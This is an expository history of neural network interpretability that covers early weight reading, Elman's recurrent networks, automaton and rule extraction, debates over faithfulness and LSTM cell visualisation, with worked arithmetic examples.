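# Explaining neural networks: from early recurrent networks to explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability

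## What is there to explain in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many simple arithmetic steps. Most of its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It might take the pixel values of a photograph and output scores for "cat" and "dog", or take codes for the letters or words of a text and output probabilities for what follows. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s under several names. The best known is explainable AI, or XAI, a broad term for methods and research meant to make AI decisions understandable to people.

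### Units, weights and gradients

The smallest part of a network is the unit, or neuron, which computes one number from other numbers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. Another, tanh, maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1. The value of a unit on a given input is its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

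Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the output. The layers in between are called "hidden" because their values appear in neither the input nor the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical image network of the period. Its last layer had 1,000 units, one for each category of object, and it was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

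Training sets the weights. They start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, and the gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (∂loss/∂weight)

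The program repeats this many thousands of times. Engineers choose the layers, the loss and the data, but nobody chooses the final weights.

The same calculus can also help interpret a network. A researcher can hold the weights fixed and ask how an output depends on the input, rather than how the loss depends on the weights. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight in w gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear formula approximates its score near a particular image I₀, with w equal to the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀. A large entry in w means that a small change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The gradient describes only small changes around I₀, so deleting the pixel altogether may have a different effect.

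### A network that carries a memory

Much of the early work on interpretability concerned recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and pass a list of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, write out the plain version. For a single layer, and without biases, it is

h_t = tanh(W[x_t, h_{t−1}])

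Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the previous step, and the square brackets join the two lists end to end. W is the table of weights, the same at every step, and tanh acts on each entry separately.

Suppose a recurrent network has one input number and one hidden unit, with a weight of 1 on the input and 0.5 on the previous hidden state, which starts at 0. If the first input is 1, the hidden state becomes tanh(1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = tanh(1) ≈ 0.76. If the next input is 0, it becomes tanh(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.76) = tanh(0.38) ≈ 0.36. This 0.36 comes entirely from the first input, since the second added 0 to the sum.

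The gradient of the hidden state with respect to the first input measures how strong the trace is. It is about 0.42 right after the first step and about 0.18 one step later. Over long sequences, this fading makes plain recurrent networks hard to train. It motivated the LSTM, a variant whose cells have a memory value that learned gates can keep, overwrite or reveal.

In a network with one unit, anyone can say what the 0.36 stands for. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, and their largest single-layer LSTM had 512 cells and about 1.3 million weights. The arithmetic in that network is no harder, but it is harder to tell what the numbers mean.

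### Why the weights are not an explanation

People call neural networks black boxes, although anyone who has the files can look up every weight and recompute every activation. Davies and Khakzar (2024) use the term in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* while noting that researchers know both the computation and the learned parameters. The companies that build the largest models have this access, yet Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that every frontier lab has a team whose job is to figure out what its own AI is doing.

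Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, attribute the difficulty of understanding a network to the length of its shortest usable description. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, the network's knowledge is stored in millions of weights. Listing them describes the computation completely but doesn't explain how the network separates cats from dogs.

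Lillicrap and Kording compare neural networks with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to value a position. Networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, apparently could not be compressed below roughly 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed versions made no sense to a human reader. Lillicrap and Kording suspect this is because so much of what a good classifier has to learn consists of particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns hold them. Still, they allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language in which a trained network can be described briefly.

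In an earlier experiment, researchers had full access to a system that certainly has a short description. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran three video games on a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor used in early Atari consoles and applied the standard analyses of neuroscience. They had the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The analyses found plenty of structure, but they did not recover the account that computer engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit.

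A good explanation of the chip existed and the methods missed it, whereas in 2019 it was unclear whether a network trained on photographs or on Go had any short explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how much of a neural network remains to be explained. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the AI startup Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most units in models of up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that units have concise descriptions and predictable activity. But Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood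 share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. These positions may be closer than they sound, because a short description of one unit is much less than an account of how millions of units jointly produce an answer.

### Three questions

The question "Why did the network do that?" is ambiguous. Someone might ask it, for example, about a recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time and has just given a high probability to a closing quotation mark.

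Someone who asks why a network produced an output may want to know which parts of the input mattered. For example, when a network predicts a closing quotation mark, they may want to know whether the opening mark forty characters back influenced the prediction, or only the full stop just before. An attribution method gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. For an image, a saliency map shows these scores as a heat map over the pixels.

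Another may want to know what the network represents, for instance whether an activation, or a pattern across many activations, indicates that the text is inside a quotation. Researchers call such a property a feature. (Confusingly, work on attribution uses the same word for an input variable.) A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the network's activations.

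The most demanding kind of explanation describes how the weights turn the opening mark into that activation, preserve it for forty steps, and use it to raise the probability of the closing mark. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation such as this one. Mechanistic interpretability is research that aims to reverse-engineer such computations, although people disagree about the exact meaning of the term.

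Davies and Khakzar make nearly the same distinctions, between explaining behaviour, interpreting representations and interpreting algorithms. They liken the first to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response without considering the mind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also note that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the output. Rudin (2018) gives an example of this limitation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For one photograph of a dog, the heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heat map for "transverse flute".

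### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

An explanation can be local, covering one output on one input, or global, covering the model's behaviour in general. Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradients to make both kinds. Their saliency map is local because it explains the output for a single photograph. For the global explanation, they started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting picture gives an impression of what the network responds to in that class, and it matches no particular photograph.

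Most of the methods in this history are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model that has already been trained, without changing it. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. Rudin argues for doing this when decisions carry high stakes. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. A model of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

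Rudin objects that post hoc explanations can match a model's outputs but misdescribe how it produces them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so a second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race. A judge who read that rule would wrongly think the original model uses race.

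Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use an invented example to show that an explanation can be useful to people without being faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights do not reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They also hold Rudin's preferred models to the same standard, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be checked.

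Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Even that is hard to measure, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists faithfulness as an open validation problem.

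### Correlation and intervention

Researchers can study a network by observing it or by intervening in it. They might observe that a unit is active whenever the text is inside a quotation, but this is a correlation, and the rest of the network may not use the unit. Intervening can test whether it does. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing part of a network or holding it constant to see how the network's behaviour changes.

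Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly in networks that classify images. For each unit they computed a selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. Then they fixed each unit's activation at zero and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage had a correlation of just 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs the correlation was negative, −0.428. The units that looked most meaningful were often ones the network could do without.

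*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), a reply published within months, reported that removing one unit tends to reduce accuracy on a few classes. The damage to those classes can be severe, but accuracy averaged over all classes hides it. A unit's selectivity predicts this class-specific damage reasonably well. The result of an ablation therefore depends on which behaviour the researcher measures.

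Removing a part also does not reveal what the part was for. Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors of their chip one at a time. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 all three games failed, and in some others only one game failed. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one game happened to depend on a function that the others did not need, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

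### Timeline, 1986–2026

The dates up to 2024 largely follow the history in Barez and colleagues.

- 1986: Geoffrey Hinton's work on what hidden units learn
- 1991: Jeffrey Elman's analysis of the hidden states of a recurrent network
- 1992–1996: extraction of finite-state automata, simple rule-following machines, from recurrent networks
- 2013–2014: saliency maps and visualisation of the layers of image networks
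- 2015: visualisation of LSTM cells
- 2016–2019: probes, the attribution methods LIME and SHAP, the explainable AI programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, and the dispute over attention weights as explanations
- 2020: the "Circuits" programme and the name "mechanistic interpretability"
- 2022–2024: circuits in language models, and sparse autoencoders for extracting features
- 2025: Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", set out by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*
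- 2026: Goodfire's case for studying units directly, and the shift of Anthropic's team towards present-day safety work, described by Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*

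## How were neural networks interpreted before deep learning?

In the 1980s many neural networks were small enough for a researcher to print their weights and look for a pattern. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, did this with a network that had learned two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape and twelve people each, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they contain 104 facts such as "Colin's mother is Victoria". The network received a person and a relationship and had to output the other person.

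### Reading the weights

Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not encode anyone's age, nationality or family relationships. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts and then examined the weights into those six units. Because exactly one person unit was active at a time, the 24 weights into each hidden unit showed directly which people switched it on or off.

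The first hidden unit distinguished English people from Italians, while most of the others ignored nationality. The second encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and the sixth encoded the branch of the family. Hinton had supplied none of these features. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. A person's aunt is a woman, whatever that person's sex. One of the six hidden units that received the relationship only predicted the sex of the answer.

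Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it on four facts left out of training. One run got all four right, and the other got three. This is a small test, but the errors in the outputs were consistent with the interpretation of the weights, because in every test case the correct person's counterpart in the other tree was also slightly active.

The weights were readable partly because Hinton used weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. Learning the facts took 573 passes through the data without decay, but Hinton ran 1,500 passes with it to get the published picture.

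Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, presented the same network to a wider audience, along with a smaller one whose mechanism they could explain completely. It had six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to detect whether the pattern was the same read from either end. Training produced two hidden units. The weights into one of them were

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

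and the other had nearly the same weights with opposite signs. Weights at mirrored positions cancel. For the symmetric pattern 100001 the sum is 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, and a negative bias then keeps both hidden units off, which leaves the output unit on. For 100000 the sum is 14.2, so one hidden unit comes on and suppresses the output. The sizes of the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gives a different sum, and only its mirror image can cancel it. This account covers all 64 possible inputs, and it is what researchers would now call a circuit.

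### Words as clusters, sentences as paths

Weights are harder to read in a recurrent network, where the effect of an input depends on what came before. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) therefore examined the hidden states instead. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words and joined them into one stream. A network with 150 hidden units received the stream one word at a time and was trained to predict the next. Each word again had its own input unit, so the input did not show which words were nouns.

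Nobody can predict such a stream exactly, so Elman compared the outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words and found them close. He then froze the weights, ran the text through once more, and saved the hidden state after every word. Averaging the states for each word gave 29 lists of 150 numbers, one list per word. Hierarchical clustering turned these into a tree by joining the most similar lists first and then joining the resulting groups. The tree had two main branches, verbs and nouns. The verbs were grouped by whether they take a direct object. The nouns were split into animate and inanimate, with further groups for humans, large animals, food and breakable things.

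Tony Plate pointed out to Elman that the averaging could produce such a tree without any learning. A hidden state depends on the preceding words, and nouns of one kind occur after similar words, so their average states would be similar anyway. Elman responded by clustering all of the roughly 27,000 individual states, and no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This removes the averaging, but a comparison with an untrained network would have answered Plate more directly, and the paper doesn't include one.

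In another test, Elman replaced "man" throughout a new text with "zog", a word the network had never received, and did not train the network further. In the new tree, "zog" took the position that "man" had occupied. The input for "zog" carried no useful information, so its position must have come from the context.

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) studied how a network moves from one state to the next, which a tree of similarities does not show. He used sentences with embedded clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats", where "feed" has to agree with "boys" even though "Mary" and "chases" come between them. The network failed when training included complex sentences from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages to 75%. Trained this way, the network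 predicted a verb that agreed with "boys" after "boys who Mary chases".

To find out where the network kept this information, Elman applied principal component analysis to its 70 hidden units. The method replaces the original axes with new ones, ordered by how much the data vary along them. A sentence then becomes a path, with one point per word. Elman compared two sentences:

- boy who boys chase chases boy
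- boys who boys chase chase boy

Along the second component, the two paths separated at the first word, stayed apart through the identical words "who boys chase", and met again at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters. On a plot of the first and eleventh components, a relative clause traced the same shape as a main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that clause was shifted again. The pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding.

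Elman chose these components by looking through the plots and warned that a linear method may give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear network. He also did not test whether moving the state along the second component changed the predicted verb, so the evidence is observational.

In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained Elman's type of network on strings whose rules they knew. The strings came from a small diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows, in which any path from start to end spells a grammatical string. After training on 60,000 strings, a network with three hidden units accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings it was tested on and, out of 130,000 random strings, only the 260 that were grammatical.

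Its hidden states formed clusters that matched the nodes of the diagram. Within a cluster, the states still differed according to the path taken to reach the node, though the task did not require this. With 15 hidden units, the network did the task equally well, but only two nodes had a single cluster, while the others were split over several. Two networks that behave the same can therefore have quite differently organised hidden states. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called such networks graded state machines because they act like machines with a few distinct states, while their hidden states vary continuously.

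### Extracting an automaton

If clusters of hidden states behave like the states of a machine, a researcher can try to write that machine down as a deterministic finite automaton. The automaton has a finite set of states, including one starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. The sets of strings that such automata can recognise are called the regular languages.

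Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced an extraction procedure that Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, later studied in detail. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and updated each hidden unit by

S_i(t+1) = g(Σ_jk W_ijk · S_j(t) · I_k(t))

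where S_j is the activation of hidden unit j, I_k is input unit k, and g squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Each weight multiplies a hidden unit by an input unit, which suits rules of the form "in this state, on this symbol, go there". One hidden unit doubles as the output, and a value above 0.5 at the end of a string means "accept". The extraction runs as follows:

1. Cut the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals. This divides the space of hidden states into q^N boxes.
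2. Start from the network's initial hidden state. Its box becomes the automaton's first state, accepting if the output unit is above 0.5.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and note the box in which the network lands. A new box becomes a new state. A box visited before only gets a new arrow.
4. Continue from each new state in the same way, trying all shorter strings before longer ones, and represent each box by the first hidden state that reached it. Stop when every state has an arrow for every symbol.
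5. Minimise the result by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

Eight units and three intervals give 6,561 boxes, and ten intervals give 100 million, but the search only visits boxes that the network reaches.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with the language of all strings that do not contain three 0s in a row. Their example network has two hidden units, and q = 3 gives nine boxes. From the first box, a 1 leads back to the same box and a 0 leads to a second. (The article prints these two symbols the wrong way round, since a loop on 0 would accept 000.) From the second box, a further 0 and a 1 lead to two more boxes, and the search ends after six. Some of the six are redundant. The string 01, for instance, leads to a new box, but what may follow it is the same as at the start, because the 1 has interrupted the run of 0s. Minimisation leaves four states:

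| State | String so far | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | does not end in 0 | B | A | yes |
| B | ends in one 0 | C | A | yes |
| C | ends in two 0s | D | A | yes |
| D | has contained 000 | D | D | no |

The automaton accepts the string 10010, which takes it through A, B, C, A and B. The string 100010 takes it through A, B and C to D, which no arrow leaves.

Omlin and Giles made their measurements on a harder language, defined by a random automaton with ten states. They trained 25 networks with eight hidden units on each of five training sets, and extracted automata with every q from 2 to 10. Different values of q often gave different automata, several of which classified the whole training set correctly. Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest of these. The table gives average error rates for the networks and for these smallest automata.

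| Training strings | Network, length 1–15 | Automaton, length 1–15 | Network, length 1,000 | Automaton, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

Strings of length 100 gave almost the same results as strings of length 1,000. The networks trained on 50 strings did worse than chance. With 300 or more training strings, the automaton extracted from a network made far fewer errors than the network itself. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors on long strings to hidden states that become less stable as a string grows. An automaton doesn't drift in this way because each step ends exactly in one of its states.

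This is a success for someone who wants to recover the language, but it is more awkward as an explanation of the network. The networks trained on 1,000 strings misclassify 4.59% of the long strings and their automata only 0.02%, so the two must disagree on at least 4.57% of them. The automaton describes the rule that the network approximates but leaves out how the network fails. Omlin and Giles compared each with the true language, whereas testing the automaton's faithfulness to the network would have required comparing the two with each other on the same strings.

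### Is the automaton in the network or in the partition?

Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* that extraction could return an automaton even when the network contained none. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction treats hidden states in the same box as one state, but they need not meet this condition. Kolen started a recurrent network with three hidden units from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. Smaller boxes would delay this separation but not prevent it.

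Kolen also argues that the complexity an observer finds in a system comes partly from how the observer divides its space of states. The example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks its position at regular intervals and writes "l" or "r" for the left or right half, producing runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. Across wheels of many speeds, these sequences form a context-free language, which no finite automaton can recognise because doing so requires counting without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead of two, the same motion yields a language of a still more complex class. Kolen accepts extraction as a way to build an automaton when the engineer intends to discard the network afterwards.

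In 1996 Mike Casey proved a result that limits this objection. If a recurrent network reliably carries out a finite-state computation despite small noise, its hidden states must fall into separate regions that correspond to the states of the minimal automaton, and a fine enough partition can recover them. Kolen's spreading network does not meet this condition, and researchers usually do not know whether a given trained network does. Das and Mozer tried to avoid the problem by building a clustering step into training, so that distinct states would form as the network learned.

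Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, tested whether ordinary training produces usable clusters in 1,350 recurrent networks, including LSTMs. They trained each network on a language with a known automaton, then ran the same strings through both to label each hidden state with the automaton state it should represent. They applied four standard clustering methods to the hidden states without using these labels. In most cases the clusters matched the automaton's states, and in well-trained networks simple linear boundaries could separate the states. These results support the assumption behind extraction for regular languages, where a correct automaton exists, but they provide little evidence about networks trained on English.

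### Rules from feedforward networks

Other researchers wanted to extract if-then rules from feedforward networks, which have no memory and compute each output from a single input. Expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, could already show which rules led to a conclusion, and neural networks were harder to explain. By 1995 there were enough rule-extraction methods for a survey to classify them.

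Many early methods translated a network into rules one unit at a time, treating each unit's incoming weights as the conditions of a rule. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun points out that this requires units with clear logical meanings, which ordinary training seldom produces. Thrun's alternative, validity interval analysis, proves rules about the network as a whole.

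Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output unit with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of −1. It assigns an input to class C when the weighted sum, including the bias, is positive. The proposed rule is "if the first input is at least 0.8, then C". The lowest possible sum under this condition is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 1 − 1 = 0.2, which is positive, so the rule holds for every input it covers, including untested ones.

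For networks with hidden layers, the program proves a rule by contradiction. It gives every unit an interval of allowed activations and restricts the output to values that would break the rule. It then tightens the intervals layer by layer, forwards and backwards, using linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If no activations fit all the intervals, no input can break the rule. To find rules to prove, Thrun started from a single example and widened the intervals around it for as long as the proof succeeded.

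Thrun tested the method on a network that computed the position of a robot arm with five joints, where some joint angles would drive the arm into the table. One simple rule covered 17.1% of all configurations: the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. But on average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and even 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe configurations is curved, so the program needed ever smaller boxes to approximate it.

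Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik gave up proof that an explanation matched the network in order to make the explanation shorter. Their method TREPAN, published in 1996, builds a decision tree, a flow chart of tests on the input, that imitates the network. It submits inputs to the network and records the outputs, without looking at weights or hidden units. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data in the lower branches because each test divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy the tests so far and using the network to classify them. Its tests can take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", which keeps the trees small.

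At each step TREPAN extends the part of the tree where it stands to gain most agreement with the network. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. One that 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and comes first. The user can stop the tree at a readable size. Because fidelity measures agreement with the network and not with the correct answers, it addresses the question that Omlin and Giles had left open. It remains a measure of behaviour, however, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations still applies.

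### Why rule extraction faded

The limits that its practitioners reported partly explain why this work lost prominence. Thrun's proofs needed many runs of linear programming, and the method could miss true rules because it treated layers separately. Thrun also doubted that compact rules exist for every network, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". Lillicrap and Kording later made much the same point in their argument about incompressible networks.

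Large networks were also a problem for automaton extraction. Splitting each cell's range into only two intervals would divide the state space of the 512-cell LSTM that Karpathy and colleagues studied in 2015 into about 10^154 boxes, and a search that creates a state for every newly visited box could run for a very long time. Some networks also have no equivalent finite automaton. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned non-regular languages.

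Researchers nevertheless continued to work on extraction. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted state machines from a network trained to predict language. In 2018, researchers replaced the fixed grid of boxes with a procedure that learns the automaton by querying the network.

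## What did visualising the units of recurrent networks show?

Automaton extraction worked best on small networks and on languages with known rules. In the 2010s, researchers trained recurrent networks with hundreds or thousands of units on ordinary text, and several of them returned to plotting activations as the network processed the text. They often used networks that predict one character at a time. Encyclopedia articles and computer programs contain many symbols that must be matched later in the text, such as brackets and quotation marks, so it is easy to see whether an activation lines up with them.

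### Parentheses in Wikipedia

In *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, Hermans and Schrauwen (2013) stacked five plain recurrent layers, each taking the hidden state of the layer below as input. They trained the stack on about 1.4 billion characters of Wikipedia text. In the version they analysed most closely, each layer had 706 units and contributed directly to the output.

To measure how long each layer kept information, they ran the same text through the network twice, with a single typo in one copy, and tracked the distance between the two hidden states. Averaged over 50,000 cases, the effect of the typo faded quickly in the bottom three layers and lasted longer in the top two. The layers of an untrained network differed far less, so training had produced most of the difference. Elman's studies had not included such a comparison.

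Hermans and Schrauwen also set one layer's contribution to the output to zero and let the network generate text. Without the top layer's contribution, it produced word-length strings of common letters, some of which resembled syllables. Without the bottom layer's, it soon produced only rare characters and symbols. They warned that one layer might be compensating for a bias in another, so the change in the text is only a rough guide to what a layer does.

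The clearest long-range behaviour involved parentheses. In one test passage, 296 characters separated the opening parenthesis from the closing one. The top layer raised the score of the closing parenthesis for the whole stretch and lowered it immediately afterwards, although the network was trained on sequences of only 250 characters. A full stop inside the parentheses ended this effect, but the dots in "e.g." did not. The network did not respond to a parenthesis that opened a sentence, and it could not handle nested parentheses.

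In another test, the network had to continue 2,000 passages that ended in an opening parenthesis. It failed to close the parenthesis properly in 12% of them, compared with 28% for a single-layer network with about the same number of parameters.

### How an LSTM cell keeps a value

Two years later, Karpathy and colleagues looked for this kind of memory in the individual cells of LSTMs. At every step, an LSTM cell computes four numbers from the input x_t and the previous hidden state h_{t−1}. For a single layer, and without biases, they are:

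- i = σ(W_i[x_t, h_{t−1}]), the input gate, which sets how much new content enters the cell
- f = σ(W_f[x_t, h_{t−1}]), the forget gate, which sets how much of the old value stays (despite the name, 1 means "keep everything")
- o = σ(W_o[x_t, h_{t−1}]), the output gate, which sets how much of the value the rest of the network receives
- g = tanh(W_g[x_t, h_{t−1}]), the new content, between −1 and 1

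The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. The cell then updates its memory value c and its activation h:

c_t = f × c_{t−1} + i × g

h_t = o × tanh(c_t)

This update avoids much of the fading that affects plain recurrent networks. It only multiplies the old value by f and adds the new content. If f stays close to 1, both the value and the gradient used in training persist over many steps.

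Suppose a cell should be on inside brackets. At an opening bracket, the gates are f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, which sets c to 1. At a closing bracket, f and i are both 0, which sets c to 0. At any other character i is 0, so c becomes f × c. If f is 0.99 at these characters, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 of the value is left after 100 of them. If f is 0.999, 0.999^100 ≈ 0.90 is left. The gate gives 0.99 when its weighted sum is about 4.6 and 0.999 when the sum is about 6.9, so a modest change in the weights greatly lengthens the memory. (σ never gives exactly 0 or 1, so a real cell can only come close to these settings.)

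Another cell could track the length of a line by counting down. At a newline, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1 set c to 1. At every other character, f = 1, i = 0.1 and g = −0.2, so c falls by 0.02. After 35 characters c is 0.3, and after 70 it is −0.4. If the weight from this cell to the output for "newline" is negative, a newline becomes more likely as the line gets longer.

### Quotes, line lengths and indentation

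Such weights are easy to write by hand. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to know whether gradient descent learns anything like them from real text, which as far as they knew nobody had shown. They used 3.3 million characters of *War and Peace*, which has almost no markup, and 6.2 million characters of Linux kernel source code, which is highly structured. They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler gated design, on each text, with one to three layers per network. The LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the plain networks.

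They then ran text through their best LSTMs and coloured each character by the value of tanh(c) in a single cell, from red for −1 to blue for +1. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and fell slowly until the next newline, much like the toy line counter. Another was on inside quotation marks. In the networks trained on source code, some cells responded to the condition after an "if" or to comments and strings, and the value of another grew with the depth of indentation.

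The quote cell worked over a passage of about 230 characters. This was surprising because training computed gradients over only 100 steps at a time, so the gradients could not reflect any benefit from holding a value for longer. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. The toy bracket cell shows how this could happen. Its rule is to hold the value until the closing bracket, regardless of distance. After 230 characters, a forget gate of 0.999 would leave 79% of the value, while a forget gate of 0.99 would leave only 10%.

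### Measuring the memory

Karpathy and colleagues supplemented their coloured example passages with several measurements over whole test sets. They called a gate left-saturated when its activation was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and computed how often each gate was in either state. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, as cells with a long memory would require. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, so no cell ignored its past entirely. The gates in the first layer mostly stayed between these thresholds, and the researchers could not explain why.

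These statistics are consistent with long memory but do not establish it, because the threshold for saturation is low. A forget gate that stayed at 0.9 would count as right-saturated, yet the cell would lose half its value in about seven steps.

A comparison with n-gram models gave more direct evidence. An n-gram model predicts the next character from how often each character followed the same n characters in the training text, so a 20-gram model uses only the previous 20 characters. (Other authors include the predicted character in the count and would call this a 21-gram model.) On *War and Peace*, the best LSTM had an average loss of 1.082 and the 20-gram model 1.195. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 34% and 30% for the correct character. On the Linux code, the losses were 0.840 and 0.889. Karpathy and colleagues considered the overall gap only weak evidence, partly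 because the n-gram model relied on a smoothing method designed for words.

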